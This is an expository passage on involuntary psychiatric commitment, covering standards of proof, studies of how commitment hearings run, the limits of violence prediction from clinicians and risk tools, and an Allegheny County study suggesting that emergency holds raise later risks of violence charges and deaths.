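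Courts apply a standard of proof to the facts that the law requires, not directly to p, and one of those facts may itself be a probability. The Virginia Commission on Mental Health Law Reform, in *A Preliminary Report and Recommendations* (2007), proposed requiring clear and convincing evidence of a "substantial likelihood" of serious harm in the near future. For physical harm, recent behaviour would have to support the finding. A judge could be almost certain that a man had threatened suicide and bought poison, and just as certain that this gave him a 30% chance of dying. The standard of proof would then be met, but the judge would still have to decide whether 30% is "substantial". The proposed wording gives no figure, so the decision would depend on how the judge weighs safety against liberty.

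### Guardianship, emergency holds and England

*Addington* concerned commitment. The standard of proof for guardianship comes mainly from state law, and most states require clear and convincing evidence that the adult is incapacitated. New Hampshire requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Burger's worry about uncertainty has less force in guardianship, because the court is judging what a person can do now, which an examiner can test. A mistake may also do more harm than in commitment, since a plenary order can transfer nearly all of a person's decisions to a guardian for years.

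California has applied the criminal standard of proof in psychiatric cases since 1979, when its supreme court ruled that a jury must find a person gravely disabled beyond a reasonable doubt before the state can impose the one-year conservatorship it uses for severe mental illness. California courts have continued to make these orders, which suggests that a state can meet the criminal standard in such cases.

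Emergency holds need much less proof. A Virginia magistrate can order emergency custody on probable cause, or reasonable grounds to believe that the person meets the criteria. According to *Between Custody and Care* (2026), a report by the state's disability-rights organisation, dLCV, the police usually take the person into custody before the magistrate signs the order. Custody lasts up to eight hours, and a second order can extend the detention by about 72 hours before a hearing. *Lessard v. Schmidt* had been stricter about timing, requiring a court to review probable cause within 48 hours of detention (Morris, *The Supreme Court Examines Civil Commitment Issues*, 1986).

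The break-even formula gives some support to a lower standard for short holds. Eight hours in custody harms a person less than 180 days in hospital, so L is smaller and the threshold falls. This argument applies only if the hold ends quickly and is followed by a decision made under a stricter standard.

In England, doctors and an approved mental health professional can detain a patient under the Mental Health Act 1983 without a court hearing first. If a tribunal later reviews the case, the hospital must justify the detention on the balance of probabilities, the English term for a preponderance of the evidence. The Mental Capacity Act 2005 uses the same standard for deciding whether someone, such as a care-home resident, lacks capacity. English law therefore allows long confinement on a standard that the U.S. Supreme Court considered too low for indefinite commitment.

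### What happens at the hearing

Before the reforms of the 1970s, commitment hearings could last only a few minutes. Hiday cites studies in which they averaged 1.6 minutes in one urban court, 1.9 minutes in Texas and 4.7 minutes in Arizona, where judges followed the psychiatrist more than 96% of the time.

North Carolina rewrote its law in 1973 to require "clear, cogent, and convincing" evidence of imminent danger. Hiday observed hearings under the new law in one mostly urban county in late 1975. Judges dismissed 59 of the 132 cases without a formal hearing because the psychiatrist recommended release or the patient agreed to treatment. The 70 full hearings averaged 18.5 minutes. In the contested hearings, psychiatrists recommended commitment for 56 people, and judges agreed for 42 of them (75%).

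This was a large improvement in procedure, but many commitments still rested on weak evidence. Judges committed 43 people in contested hearings, and Hiday concluded that for 27 of them not even a preponderance of the evidence showed imminent danger. One had thrown a small rock five feet towards relatives fifteen feet away. Another had slept outdoors in a sleeping bag in freezing weather. In one hearing a lawyer rebutted every allegation against his client, whose "withdrawn behavior" had consisted of listening to the World Series in his bedroom. The judge conceded there was no evidence of danger but deferred to the psychiatrist's report, because psychiatrists had "tests and tricks not known to us". Hiday judged the evidence herself, so her count is open to dispute, but she deliberately used a lower standard than the judges were supposed to apply.

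Asking about imminent danger seemed to affect the outcome. In 37% of the hearings, neither the judge nor the lawyer raised the issue, and the judge committed every person whom the psychiatrist recommended committing. When either of them did raise it, judges released 43% of the people recommended for commitment. Lawyers may have asked more questions when the case was already weak, so the questions may not explain the whole difference.

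*A Comparison of Commitment and Recommitment Hearings* (Parry, Turkheimer and Hundley, 1992) covered all 374 hearings at one Virginia state hospital in the summer of 1988, except those mainly about substance abuse. Lawyers did not question the clinical examiner's conclusions in 93% of hearings, and in 64% they did not confer with their clients before or during the hearing. The court paid them a flat fee per case. First commitment hearings averaged 16.7 minutes, and 70% ended in involuntary hospitalisation.

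Hearings to renew a commitment were shorter, averaging 10.5 minutes, and 98% ended in further confinement. Only one of 184 patients went free, and that patient was one of only two people in the study with a private lawyer. Burger had counted on continuing review to catch mistakes, but at this hospital the later hearings were less thorough than the first ones. Parry and colleagues think the lawyers and examiners may have assumed that the hospital would already have discharged anyone ready to leave.

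In the hearings studied, nobody presented explicit evidence for 40.5% of the grounds on which judges relied. This share was highest for inability to care for oneself, at 44%, compared with 15% for danger to oneself. Some evidence may have been in the patient's file, but judges did not look at the file during 79% of hearings.

More recent information from Virginia is more limited. The Washington Times (2007) reported preliminary figures showing that about 60% of roughly 1,400 hearings held in one month of that year took less than 15 minutes. In dLCV's survey of 79 people who had recently gone through the process or were still in it, 24% said they had no assigned lawyer, and three said they had been too heavily medicated to stay awake for the hearing. The sample is small and may not be representative, and some respondents may not have remembered or recognised a lawyer they met during a crisis.

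### Does the standard change anything?

The Supreme Court doubted that jurors understand the differences between the three standards. Burger wrote that analysing them might be "largely an academic exercise" and that he had found no study comparing how juries apply all three. He defended the choice of standard partly as a sign of how much society values liberty. The hearings in North Carolina and Virginia support a harsher criticism, that the choice between "preponderance" and "clear and convincing" makes no practical difference when the judge trusts the psychiatrist and the lawyer stays silent, because nobody is testing the evidence against either standard.

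Even a judge who looks at the evidence may commit someone on too little of it out of concern for safety. The Virginia commission hurried out its report after a student with an earlier commitment order killed 32 people at Virginia Tech. The report recorded some members' concern that, when the petitioner has no lawyer, judges might commit people without clear and convincing evidence for fear of what those people might do.

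A defender of the standard can reply that it keeps weak cases out of court, because a psychiatrist who expects to lose a case will not bring it. *Process analysis of judges' commitment decisions* (Bursztajn, Gutheil and colleagues, 1986) followed 35 patients before five Massachusetts judges. Nearly all the hearings ended in commitment, and the paper suggests that psychiatrists may have been petitioning too rarely. *The Negotiation of Involuntary Civil Commitment* (1984) describes a court where the public defender, the state's attorney and hospital staff settled cases among themselves before a judge heard them, often by arranging a voluntary admission. In Hiday's county, some lawyers threatened to make psychiatrists testify in person, and some psychiatrists then changed their recommendation to release.

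Careful petitioning and automatic approval would both produce a high commitment rate, so the rate can't show whether this reply is right. Hiday's cases suggest that deterrence was at best partial. By her count, 26 of the 64 contested cases involved no danger, and psychiatrists had recommended commitment in 23 of those 26. None of these studies compared the same court under two different standards, so the effect of the wording remains unknown.

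There is better evidence that enforcement matters. Hiday returned to North Carolina in 1979 and analysed 442 hearings from across the state. Judges now followed only 62% of recommendations to commit, and the strength of the evidence of danger influenced their decisions more than anything else she measured. The state's appeal court had heard 25 commitment cases in about two years and consistently overturned orders that lacked evidence of dangerous behaviour. Hiday thinks this made trial judges more careful, because they dislike being overruled. In Iowa, which had also reformed its law, appeal courts had not overturned any such orders, and trial judges went on ignoring the new requirements.

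## How well can clinicians and statistical tools predict danger?

A judge who commits someone as dangerous relies on a forecast, usually a psychiatrist's. Such forecasts are hard to test because hospitals keep the people they consider dangerous, so nobody learns what those people would have done if released. The best early evidence came after two court rulings forced New York and Pennsylvania to move hundreds of patients out of high-security hospitals.

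### Patients freed by court order

New York officials declared Johnnie Baxstrom mentally ill while he was serving a prison sentence and held him in a state hospital for such prisoners. When his sentence ran out in 1961, the state kept him there under a civil commitment. In *Baxstrom v. Herold* (1966), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that New York had denied him equal protection by not giving him a new hearing on whether he was still dangerous. The state then had to transfer 967 patients to ordinary mental hospitals. According to *The Prediction of Violent Criminal Behavior*, Monahan's review of the early research, these patients were reputed to be among the most dangerous in the state. The receiving hospitals set up secure wards and gave their staff judo lessons.

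The sociologists Henry Steadman and Joseph Cocozza followed 967 patients for four years after they left hospitals for the criminally insane. Only 26 (3%) had to return to one. In a sample of 199 men, 20% assaulted someone, in hospital or outside, according to Herbert Silverberg, a lawyer for mental patients in Washington, D.C., who tabulated Steadman's data.

Five years after the Baxstrom ruling, patients at a Pennsylvania maximum-security hospital won a similar case, *Dixon v. Pennsylvania*. Thornberry and Jacoby's *The criminally insane* describes the release of 586 patients whom the hospital did not consider cured. Monahan gives a smaller number, 438, and reports that 14% of them injured another person within four years.

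In both states, at least four out of five people held under maximum security harmed nobody, as far as the researchers could discover. But *The Community Adjustment and Criminal Activity of the Baxstrom Patients* (1972), by Steadman and Keveles, found only 27% of the patients in the community after four years, with about half in ordinary mental hospitals and 14% dead. In the sample of 199 men, 98 reached the community at some point, and 14 of those 98 were violent there. The men were 47 years old on average when they left maximum security and had spent about 14 years in institutions, so younger patients who had just entered hospital might have behaved worse.

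Some evidence also suggests that the hospitals' staff could tell safer patients from more dangerous ones. Silverberg compares the Baxstrom men with 312 men whom the state had transferred before the ruling. In the ordinary hospitals, 5.8% of the earlier group were assaultive, compared with 15.1% of the Baxstrom men. However, the earlier group was ten years older and less than half as likely to have a conviction for violent crime, so the staff may have needed only age and criminal record to choose them.

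More recent figures from Oregon are less reassuring about release. ProPublica's *Oregon Board Says Those Found Criminally Insane Rarely Commit New Crimes* traced 220 people acquitted of felonies by reason of insanity whom the state freed between 2008 and 2015. Within three years, 51 of them (23%) were charged with attacking others. The share facing new felony charges was 16%, about the same as for people leaving Oregon's prisons. Charges are an imperfect measure of violence, since some of those charged may be innocent and police never hear of many assaults.

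### How clinicians have done

In the Baxstrom and Dixon cases, states had held whole categories of patients. Other researchers have tested clinicians' predictions about particular people. The positive predictive value is the share of people judged dangerous who go on to cause harm, and the rest are false positives. Monahan lists eight studies, including the Baxstrom and Dixon follow-ups, and the highest positive predictive value among them was 46%. That figure, from Maryland's Patuxent Institution, counts any new offence, violent or not.

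The most thorough of the eight studies took ten years and covered almost 600 offenders in Massachusetts. At least two psychiatrists, two psychologists and a social worker examined each man separately, gave him a full set of psychological tests and compiled his history. In the five years after release, 34.7% of the men whom the team had judged dangerous committed a serious assault, compared with 8% of those it had judged safe. The men judged dangerous were about four times as likely to commit a serious assault, but the team was wrong about roughly two-thirds of them.

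Less careful assessments did worse. California's prison system used case histories and psychiatric reports to label about one in five of more than 7,000 parolees as potentially aggressive. Over the next year, 3.1 per 1,000 of that group committed a violent crime, compared with 2.8 per 1,000 of the rest. In New York, pairs of psychiatrists assessed defendants who were unfit to stand trial and judged 60% of them dangerous. After release, police rearrested 14% of the "dangerous" group for a violent crime and 16% of the others.

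One reason may be that psychiatrists based their opinion on the criminal charge. In 256 cases that Silverberg tabulated, they judged 71% of people accused of violence against a person to be dangerous, but only 49% of those accused of property offences. A court that treats such an opinion as independent evidence may count the accusation twice.

*The Accuracy of Predictions of Violence to Others* (Lidz, Mulvey and Gardner, 1993) compared 357 patients whom clinicians in a psychiatric emergency department expected to be violent with 357 similar patients who had raised no such concern. The study used interviews with the patients and people who knew them, which uncover far more violence than arrest records do. Over six months, 53% of the patients who had raised concern were violent, compared with 36% of the others. The clinicians did better than chance with men but not with women, whose violence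 they underestimated.

These results are better than the earlier ones partly because violence, measured this way, was common among the patients. When more than a third of the people who raise no concern turn out to be violent, even a mediocre forecaster will often be right to predict violence in the others.

### Why rare harms produce mostly false alarms

A group's base rate is the share of its members who will be violent within a given period. To see how much it matters, suppose a tool has a sensitivity of 70%, meaning it flags 70% of the people who will be violent, and a specificity of 70%, meaning it clears 70% of the people who won't be. The table shows the tool's results for two groups of 1,000 people.

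| Result | 50 of 1,000 would be violent | 300 of 1,000 would be violent |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and would be violent | 35 | 210 |
| Flagged, but harmless | 285 | 210 |
| Cleared, but would be violent | 15 | 90 |
| Cleared, and harmless | 665 | 490 |
| Share of flagged people who would be violent | 11% | 50% |

The tool is equally good in both groups, but nearly nine out of ten people it flags in the first group are harmless. That group has 950 harmless people and 50 dangerous ones, so the tool wrongly flags 285 people (30% of 950) and correctly flags 35 (70% of 50).

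For any tool, if s is the sensitivity, c the specificity and b the base rate, the positive predictive value is

s × b / (s × b + (1 − c) × (1 − b))

A flag multiplies the odds of violence by s / (1 − c), which here is 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3. It makes the odds even for someone from the second group, who starts at 3 to 7, but raises them only to about 1 to 8 for someone from the first group, who starts at 1 to 19.

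A tool would have to be far more accurate to meet the standard of clear and convincing evidence, which demands roughly 75% certainty. For three-quarters of the people it flagged in the first group to be dangerous, a tool that still caught 35 of the 50 could raise only about 12 false alarms among the 950 harmless people, a specificity of nearly 99%. Suicide is even rarer. If 50 of 10,000 patients would kill themselves within a year, the 70% tool would flag 35 of them and 2,985 others, so only about 1% of the people it flagged would kill themselves.

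Steadman and Cocozza looked for a way to predict which of the 98 released Baxstrom men would be violent. The best predictors were being under 50 and having a high score on a scale of past offending, which covered juvenile record, previous arrests, violent convictions and the seriousness of the original offence. Of the 36 men with both, 11 were violent, compared with 3 of the other 62. The rule thus had a sensitivity of 79% and a specificity of 70%, but only 31% of the men it picked out were violent. These figures probably overstate how well the rule would work on a new group, because the researchers chose the cut-off points after seeing who had been violent.

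Detaining all 36 would have meant 28 mistakes, with 25 harmless men held and 3 violent men released. Releasing everyone would have meant 14 mistakes. Monahan quotes Steadman and Cocozza's conclusion that the best statistical strategy was to predict that nobody would be dangerous. That conclusion treats the two kinds of mistake as equally bad, and the break-even formula gives a different answer if an assault is much worse than an unnecessary detention. But Steadman and Cocozza also thought that society would probably find it unacceptable to ignore the risk.

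### Risk-assessment tools

Since the late 1980s, clinicians have increasingly used structured tools to assess the risk of violence. An actuarial tool combines known risk factors by a fixed rule to produce a probability. With a structured-judgment tool, the clinician goes through a fixed list of factors, then uses their own judgment to rate the risk as low, moderate or high. Fazel and Wolf (2018), in *Selecting a risk assessment tool to use in practice*, count more than 200 of these tools in criminal justice and forensic psychiatry, where their use is typically mandatory.

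*Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012) pooled 73 samples, with nearly 25,000 people from 13 countries, to test nine of the most common tools. Anyone rated moderate or high risk counted as flagged. Tools for predicting violence flagged 92% of the people who later became violent, but cleared only 36% of those who did not. In the typical sample, 41% of flagged people went on to be violent, and 91% of cleared people did not. Tools for predicting sexual offences were right about only 23% of the people they flagged.

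These results came from groups in which violence was common, with a typical base rate of 32%. Fazel and colleagues expected the tools to be right less often in general psychiatry, where violence is rarer. With the same sensitivity and specificity and a base rate of 5%, a hospital that detained everyone a tool flagged would hold 654 of every 1,000 patients, and 46 of those 654 (7%) would be violent.

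The review also converts its results into a "number needed to detain", the number of flagged people a state would have to confine to prevent one violent offence. The median was two, while an earlier review, from 2001, put it at six. Neither figure accounts for how long people would be confined. The studies in the 2012 review followed people for about four years on average, and detaining two people for that long to prevent one offence would deprive them of far more liberty than detaining them for a weekend.

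Tools also tend to be less accurate for new patients than for the people whose data went into building them. The MacArthur Violence Risk Assessment Study followed about 1,000 patients after they left American psychiatric hospitals, and its researchers built a model that used a series of questions to sort patients into risk groups. When they tried it on new patients, the model's predicted rates of violence were 1% for the low-risk group and 64% for the high-risk group, but the actual rates were 9% and 35%. A slightly broader definition of violence raised the actual high-risk rate to 49%. The model still separated the two groups clearly, but a judge who relied on the 64% figure would have substantially overestimated a high-risk patient's chance of violence.

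Larger datasets and machine learning haven't solved the problem of predicting suicide. Spittal and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, reviewed 53 studies with more than 35 million medical records. The algorithms were good at identifying people who would not harm themselves, but they missed more than half of those who later died by suicide or went to hospital after harming themselves. Of the people classed as high risk, 6% later died by suicide. That share is much higher than in the general population, but confining everyone in the high-risk class would mean confining about 16 people who would not have died by suicide for each one who would have.

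### The mistakes nobody sees

When a hospital releases someone who then attacks a neighbour, everyone involved learns that the release was a mistake, but a patient detained unnecessarily has no way to prove that he would have been harmless. Staff can attribute his calm on the ward to being there, and his calm after discharge to the treatment.

In a chapter that appeared alongside Silverberg's, Nicholas Petris, one of the California legislators behind the 1967 Lanterman-Petris-Short Act, argued that clinicians predict too much violence partly because they see only the predictions that succeed. He added that a clinician might also call a patient dangerous because the law offered no other way to treat someone who refused care.

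Clinicians can't learn from their mistakes without feedback. Schwitzgebel, writing in the same volume, observed that legal staff too seldom hear about people who were presumed dangerous but were not. According to Silverberg, hardly any state hospitals or psychiatrists kept figures on how their predictions turned out. He had heard psychiatrists testify that one patient was dangerous to himself because normal people feared him and might attack him, and that another was dangerous because he feared other people and might attack them. The hospitals had no routine way to find out whether either theory was wrong.

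Statistical tools have a similar problem. Their designers can learn only from people whose later behaviour they can observe, mostly people whom somebody decided to release. If the released patients were safer than the detained ones in ways the records don't capture, the tool will underestimate the risk from the detained. If they were no safer, the hospital had no good reason to detain the others. The records alone can't show which is true.

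Hospitals can reply that a patient they judge dangerous, treat and release may be harmless because the treatment worked, and that a follow-up study would wrongly count him as a false positive. Fazel and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing studies that rated people in advance, when a high rating would probably have led to extra help, with studies that rated them afterwards from old records. The tools were about equally accurate in both, which suggests that the effect is small, but the researchers still wanted clinical trials to test it directly.

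The clearest evidence comes from cases in which courts overruled clinicians. At Patuxent, courts released 286 patients whom the staff still considered dangerous. Within three years, 46% of those released directly into the community had committed a new offence of some kind, as had 39% of those who first had a trial period of release. Only 7% of patients who left on the staff's recommendation and continued treatment as outpatients reoffended. The staff's judgment evidently had some predictive value, although the outpatient treatment may explain part of the gap. Even so, more than half of the patients released against the staff's advice had no detected offence within three years, and following that advice would have kept them confined.

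Schwitzgebel suggested short conditional releases under close supervision, because dangerous behaviour may occur only in settings that a hospital can't reproduce. He cites an Illinois case in which a man had been confined for six years as sexually dangerous and four psychiatrists could not say whether he had recovered. All four thought that some form of release might be feasible, and the appeal court asked the trial court to consider a halfway house. Such a release lets clinicians observe behaviour that they can't observe during confinement, at some risk to the public.

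### Where prediction works better

Many psychiatrists now reject the conclusion that they can't predict violence at all. *Risk of Violence by Psychiatric Patients* says experts generally accepted that conclusion thirty years earlier but no longer do, because a range of methods consistently beat chance. The violence tools in the 2012 review also beat chance on average. Given a randomly chosen person who became violent and another who did not, they scored the violent person higher about 72% of the time. Fazel and colleagues point out that tools for predicting heart disease are about as accurate. However, a false alarm about violence can lead to confinement in a locked ward, while one about heart disease usually leads to pills or advice.

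Predictions over days or weeks also seem to be more accurate than predictions over years. In a hospital study by Apperson and colleagues, 75% of the newly admitted patients whom clinicians expected to be assaultive were violent, compared with 12.5% of the others. These patients had entered hospital because they seemed dangerous to others, so their base rate of violence was probably high, which would make the clinicians look more accurate than they would with ordinary patients. But short-term predictions should also be more accurate because violence depends on circumstances, and a clinician knows much more about a patient's circumstances this week than about those three years from now.

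Monahan's later monograph, *Clinical Prediction of Violent Behavior*, describes a man who told his therapist he intended to kill a woman who had rejected him. He committed no violence during the two months she was away, but killed her shortly after she returned. The monograph also cites a study of 327 men released from Massachusetts prisons, in which 65% of those who had a satisfactory job in the first three months completed their parole, compared with 36% of the others. A forecast made before release can't use this information.

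This gives some support to short emergency holds, which require predictions only a few days ahead, but much less to orders that last for months or years. Even emergency predictions may still often be wrong, because few people in a crisis commit serious violence or suicide in any given week.

Prediction can also be used to decide who gets help first. If a flag leads to a home visit or an earlier appointment, the 285 false alarms in the example take up staff time and perhaps cause some embarrassment, but nobody loses their freedom. The 2012 review recommends something similar, using tools to screen out people at low risk and to help clinicians plan care for the rest. Typically, ten people rated low-risk by a violence tool could be discharged before one of them committed a violent act. The review warns against using the tools alone to decide on detention or release, because they can only sort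 groups roughly and cannot reliably predict what one person will do.

Even so, a judge has to decide, and a structured tool may be better than an unaided opinion. Fazel and colleagues prefer the tools because they are more transparent and consistent, so a lawyer can check which facts went into a rating and challenge them. They found actuarial tools no more accurate than structured judgment, which suggests that a fixed formula isn't essential. More information doesn't necessarily help. *Clinical Prediction of Violent Behavior* describes an experiment in which psychologists predicted students' grades less accurately, but more confidently, from 22 facts than from just four of them.

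It is less clear whether using a tool prevents violence, and the 2012 review called for clinical trials on that question. Secure hospitals use the tools routinely, but *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) still described uncertainty about the extent and quality of the evidence on how well they predict violence.

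## What follows an emergency psychiatric hold, and does it prevent harm?

A doctor who orders an emergency psychiatric hold is predicting what a person will do over the next few days, and the hold is worthwhile only if the person comes to less harm than they would have without it. Most American counties can't check this because they keep no usable records of holds. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is an exception because in 2014 it built software that records each case from the first telephone call to the doctor's decision. The county can match those records to data on criminal charges, autopsies, wages and stays in homeless shelters. Emanuel and colleagues used these records to follow people through the system and estimate how the holds affected them.

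### From evaluation to a 180-day order

The sample consists of 16,630 adults under 65 whom an emergency doctor evaluated for the first time between June 2014 and the end of 2023.

| Step | People | Share of all evaluated | Share of the previous step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor evaluates the person | 16,630 | 100% | – |
| Doctor orders a hold of up to 5 days | 12,909 | 78% | 78% |
| Hospital doctors ask for up to 20 days | 6,551 | 39.4% | 51% |
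| Magistrate agrees | 4,759 | 28.6% | 73% |
| Doctors ask for up to 90 days | 1,054 | 6.3% | 22% |
| Magistrate agrees | 954 | 5.7% | 91% |
| Doctors ask for up to 180 days | 141 | 0.8% | 15% |

In Allegheny County, the legal authority to hold patients expired within five days for 63% of those whom doctors held. Magistrates refused 27% of the first requests for more time but only 9% of the requests for 90 days. Judges in the 1988 Virginia hearings also almost never refused a renewal. Allegheny's low refusal rate for 90-day requests may be due to selection rather than lax review, since doctors made these requests for only about a fifth of eligible patients, presumably the most ill.

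Long stays are probably more common than the table suggests, because it includes only each person's first evaluation. The county's full records cover 45,100 evaluations of 27,689 people. About one in ten of the sampled people whom doctors held were evaluated again within three months.

Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, paid about $670 a day for an average stay of 12.5 days, or nearly $8,400 in total. This stay is much longer than five days, perhaps because a few very long stays raise the average, Medicaid patients stay longer than others, or many people remain as voluntary patients after the hold expires.

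Other states divide the process differently. Pim Welle, one of the three researchers and the chief data scientist at the county's human services department, compared several states in an interview with the psychiatrist Awais Aftab, *Q&A with Pim Welle on the New York Fed Staff Report*. The table adds California, whose Lanterman-Petris-Short Act sets out the most steps.

| State | Who decides on the first hold | How long it lasts | What comes next |
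|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | One emergency doctor of any specialty | Up to 5 days | A magistrate can order up to 20 days, then 90 or 180 |
| North Carolina | Two doctors, who must agree within 24 hours | Up to 10 days | A judge decides on any extension |
| Florida | A police officer or a clinician | Up to 72 hours | The hospital petitions a court, which can order months of treatment |
| California | A police officer or an authorised clinician | Up to 72 hours | The hospital can certify 14 more days, subject to a hearing within four days; longer orders depend on the ground |

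A Californian can therefore spend more than two weeks in hospital before a judge hears the case, unless the patient asks for a judge sooner. A hearing officer should have reviewed the certification by then. After the 14 days, the hospital can keep a suicidal patient for another 14. It can seek up to 30 more days or a one-year conservatorship for a gravely disabled patient, and it can ask a court for 180 days for a patient dangerous to others. In Florida, a court becomes involved sooner.

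Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has 307 commitments a year per 100,000 people. Florida's rate is about three times as high, which Welle attributes to Florida's rules. Some of the gap may come from how holds are counted, since Pennsylvania records a hold only after a doctor agrees to it, while in Florida a police officer's decision counts as a hold.

### Why doctors hold people when they are unsure

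Welle asked one doctor how often he finished an evaluation feeling certain about his decision, and the doctor said "rarely". Doctors in the county held 78% of the people they evaluated, so most of their uncertain evaluations must have ended in a hold.

The usual explanation is that doctors are blamed more for a death after release than for an unnecessary admission. Aftab, a psychiatrist, writes in *Groundbreaking Analysis Upends Our Understanding of Psychiatric Holds* that a suicide can bring a lawsuit, a complaint to the medical board and questions from regulators, but doctors face no penalty if a patient loses a job or a flat because of a hold. He thinks many holds serve to manage the hospital's risk, and that the doctors who order them don't really expect the patient to benefit. MindSite News' *In Pittsburgh, Involuntary Psych Hospitalizations Do More Harm Than Good* (2025) also reports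 that risk-aversion and fear of liability often drive decisions in less clear-cut cases.

In March 2012, a shooting at a psychiatric hospital in Pittsburgh added to the pressure. Medical staff had been considering the gunman for another involuntary evaluation. Hospital administrators told the researchers that doctors also hear from exhausted relatives who have run out of other options, and from people who fear for their own safety.

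This is testimony, and no one has measured how many holds fear of liability causes. But something other than the patient's condition clearly matters, because doctors in the same hospitals hold very different shares of the people they evaluate. Of the 424 doctors in the sample, 46 held every person they evaluated, while one held only 11%. Some of the 46 probably saw few patients, or worked in hospitals where nearly everyone is held. But a doctor who held people at the county's average rate would have about a 2% chance of holding 15 in a row, so luck alone would produce perhaps ten such doctors. Psychiatrists held fewer people than other doctors did. Doctors with less than ten years' experience also held fewer than those with more, which doesn't fit the idea that junior doctors are the most defensive.

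A shortage of alternatives also makes holds more likely. The county's most intensive community service, which sees patients three to five times a week, has room for about 500 people and took on only about 25 new ones in 2024. Stanford Impact Labs' *Can We Do Better Than Involuntary Hospitalization?* reports that more than 3,700 residents are involuntarily hospitalised each year. A doctor who wants someone to receive close attention this week may have only a locked ward to offer. A worker in another emergency department, commenting on an essay about the Allegheny study, described doctors telling patients what to say to qualify for a hold, because the hospital's good psychiatric unit took only people with a hold or private insurance.

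Psychiatric beds also run short. In 6% of the Allegheny hospitalisations, the researchers could find no stay on a psychiatric ward, and they suggest that some of these people waited in the emergency department because no bed was free. This practice is known as psychiatric boarding. In 2014, Washington State's supreme court ruled that the state's commitment law did not allow officials to place patients in emergency rooms and ordinary hospital wards merely because the psychiatric facilities were full.

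A doctor can also suggest that the patient sign in voluntarily. The researchers removed 1,066 such people from their data. If Szasz was right that voluntary admission is often coercive, the official number of holds understates how many people entered the hospital because they could otherwise have been held.

### Using the doctors as a lottery

Comparing people who were held with people who went home can't show whether holds work, because doctors try to hold the people at highest risk. Emanuel and colleagues made that simple comparison and found no significant difference in deaths or violent-crime charges. Holds could have no effect, they could reduce high-risk patients' risk to the level of lower-risk patients, or they could help some patients and harm others.

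An experiment would settle the matter, but no ethics board would let researchers confine people at random. The researchers instead used the way Allegheny emergency departments assign patients to doctors. When a doctor finishes with one patient, they take the most urgent case waiting, and state law requires the evaluation to happen within two hours of arrival. Within a given hospital and shift, chance therefore largely decides whether a person sees a doctor who holds nearly everyone or one who sends many people home. Economists have long used the same method to study the effects of prison, since some judges are much harsher than others.

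Suppose 1,000 people see lenient doctors, who hold 64% of their patients, and 1,000 similar people see strict doctors, who hold 93%. These are the actual rates near the two ends of the county's range. The strict doctors hold 290 more people. If chance made the two groups alike, and the doctors affect their patients only by holding or releasing them, any later difference between the groups must come from those 290 extra holds. If three more of the strict doctors' patients die, a hold raised the chance of death by 3 in 290, or about one percentage point.

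The calculation applies only to people for whom the decision depended on which doctor they saw. The researchers call them judgment calls and estimate that they make up 43% of everyone evaluated. Because each person saw only one doctor, nobody can identify individual judgment calls, but the group can be described. Compared with everyone evaluated, they were more likely to be men, to have a previous criminal charge (34% against 22%) and to have a previous emergency visit (51% against 30%). Relatives had referred 63% of them, compared with 49% overall. Among people whose medical history was available to the county, they were somewhat less likely to have a diagnosis of serious mental illness.

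The study measures danger to others by violent-crime charges within three months, and danger to self by deaths from suicide or overdose. The ranges below are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Outcome within three months | Judgment-call patients who went home | Added by a hold | Range consistent with the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent-crime charge | 3.3% | 2.6 points | about 0.4 to 4.8 points |
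| Death by suicide or overdose | 1.1% | 1.0 point | about 0.2 to 1.8 points |

According to these estimates, a hold nearly doubled the risk of both things it exists to prevent. The effect was still there after a year, when the increase was 3.3 points for charges and 2.4 points for deaths. Holding a person in hospital for days should have lowered the first month's figures, if anything, since a patient on a locked ward has fewer chances to be charged with assaulting someone outside. (The paper's text, which Aftab repeats, also attributes increases of this size to a ten-point rise in a doctor's tendency to hold people. The paper's own table of results shows that they are the effect of the hold itself.)

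### How far to trust the result

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York published the paper in July 2025 as a staff report, without the peer review that a medical journal would require. Economists usually circulate their work this way, and Welle says the team spent two years collecting criticism. There seems to be no revised version. Emanuel and colleagues repeated the estimates on the bank's blog in October 2025, and the paper had the same title on the programme for the American Economic Association's January conference session, *Mental Health Care and Its Impacts* (2026). A catalogue of economics papers still listed it as a 2025 staff report in May 2026.

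The sharpest critic is the writer Freddie deBoer, who believes that forced treatment saved his own life. In *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky*, he doubts that patients are assigned to doctors at random. A triage nurse may steer hard cases to a particular colleague, or a doctor may time a lunch break to avoid one. Welle replies that the claim of random assignment covers only first evaluations within the same shift, and that it can be checked. A doctor's strictness was unrelated to the patient's age, sex, race, previous emergency visits or reason for referral. DeBoer had already argued that the severity of symptoms matters most and that no database records it. He is right that this check can't rule out hidden steering. But such steering would have to send worse cases to strict doctors without showing up in patients' histories or in the concerns that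 relatives and police officers reported, which are at least rough signs of severity.

DeBoer also points out that the people doctors held were more likely to be seriously mentally ill than those who went home (45% against 29% in the paper, among people with a known medical history). This would make a direct comparison of the two groups misleading, but the study compares the patients of strict doctors with those of lenient ones, and those groups looked alike. He also wrongly describes the study's judgment calls as patients on whom two doctors had disagreed.

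His doubt about what else doctors do is harder to answer. The method fails if strict and lenient doctors differ in some other way that affects their patients. The researchers reply that different doctors treat the patient on the ward, and that a strict emergency doctor's patients were no more likely than others to have their holds extended. This covers only the people who were held. Those who went home may have done better partly because a doctor willing to release people also takes the time to calm them, call a relative or find an appointment. If so, the study shows the benefit of being released by a careful doctor, and a hospital that only told strict doctors to release more people might see less benefit.

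The method also works only if strict doctors would hold everyone whom lenient doctors would hold, at least on average. A doctor might instead be strict about suicide threats and relaxed about threats of violence. Welle says the tests show a high correlation in how doctors treat different kinds of patient. That seems generous, since the paper's figures are all positive but run only from about 0.2 to 0.4, though doctors who see a few dozen patients will look inconsistent by chance alone. More reassuringly, the results held up when the researchers measured each doctor's strictness separately for people who had and had not attempted suicide, and for people who did and did not seem dangerous to others.

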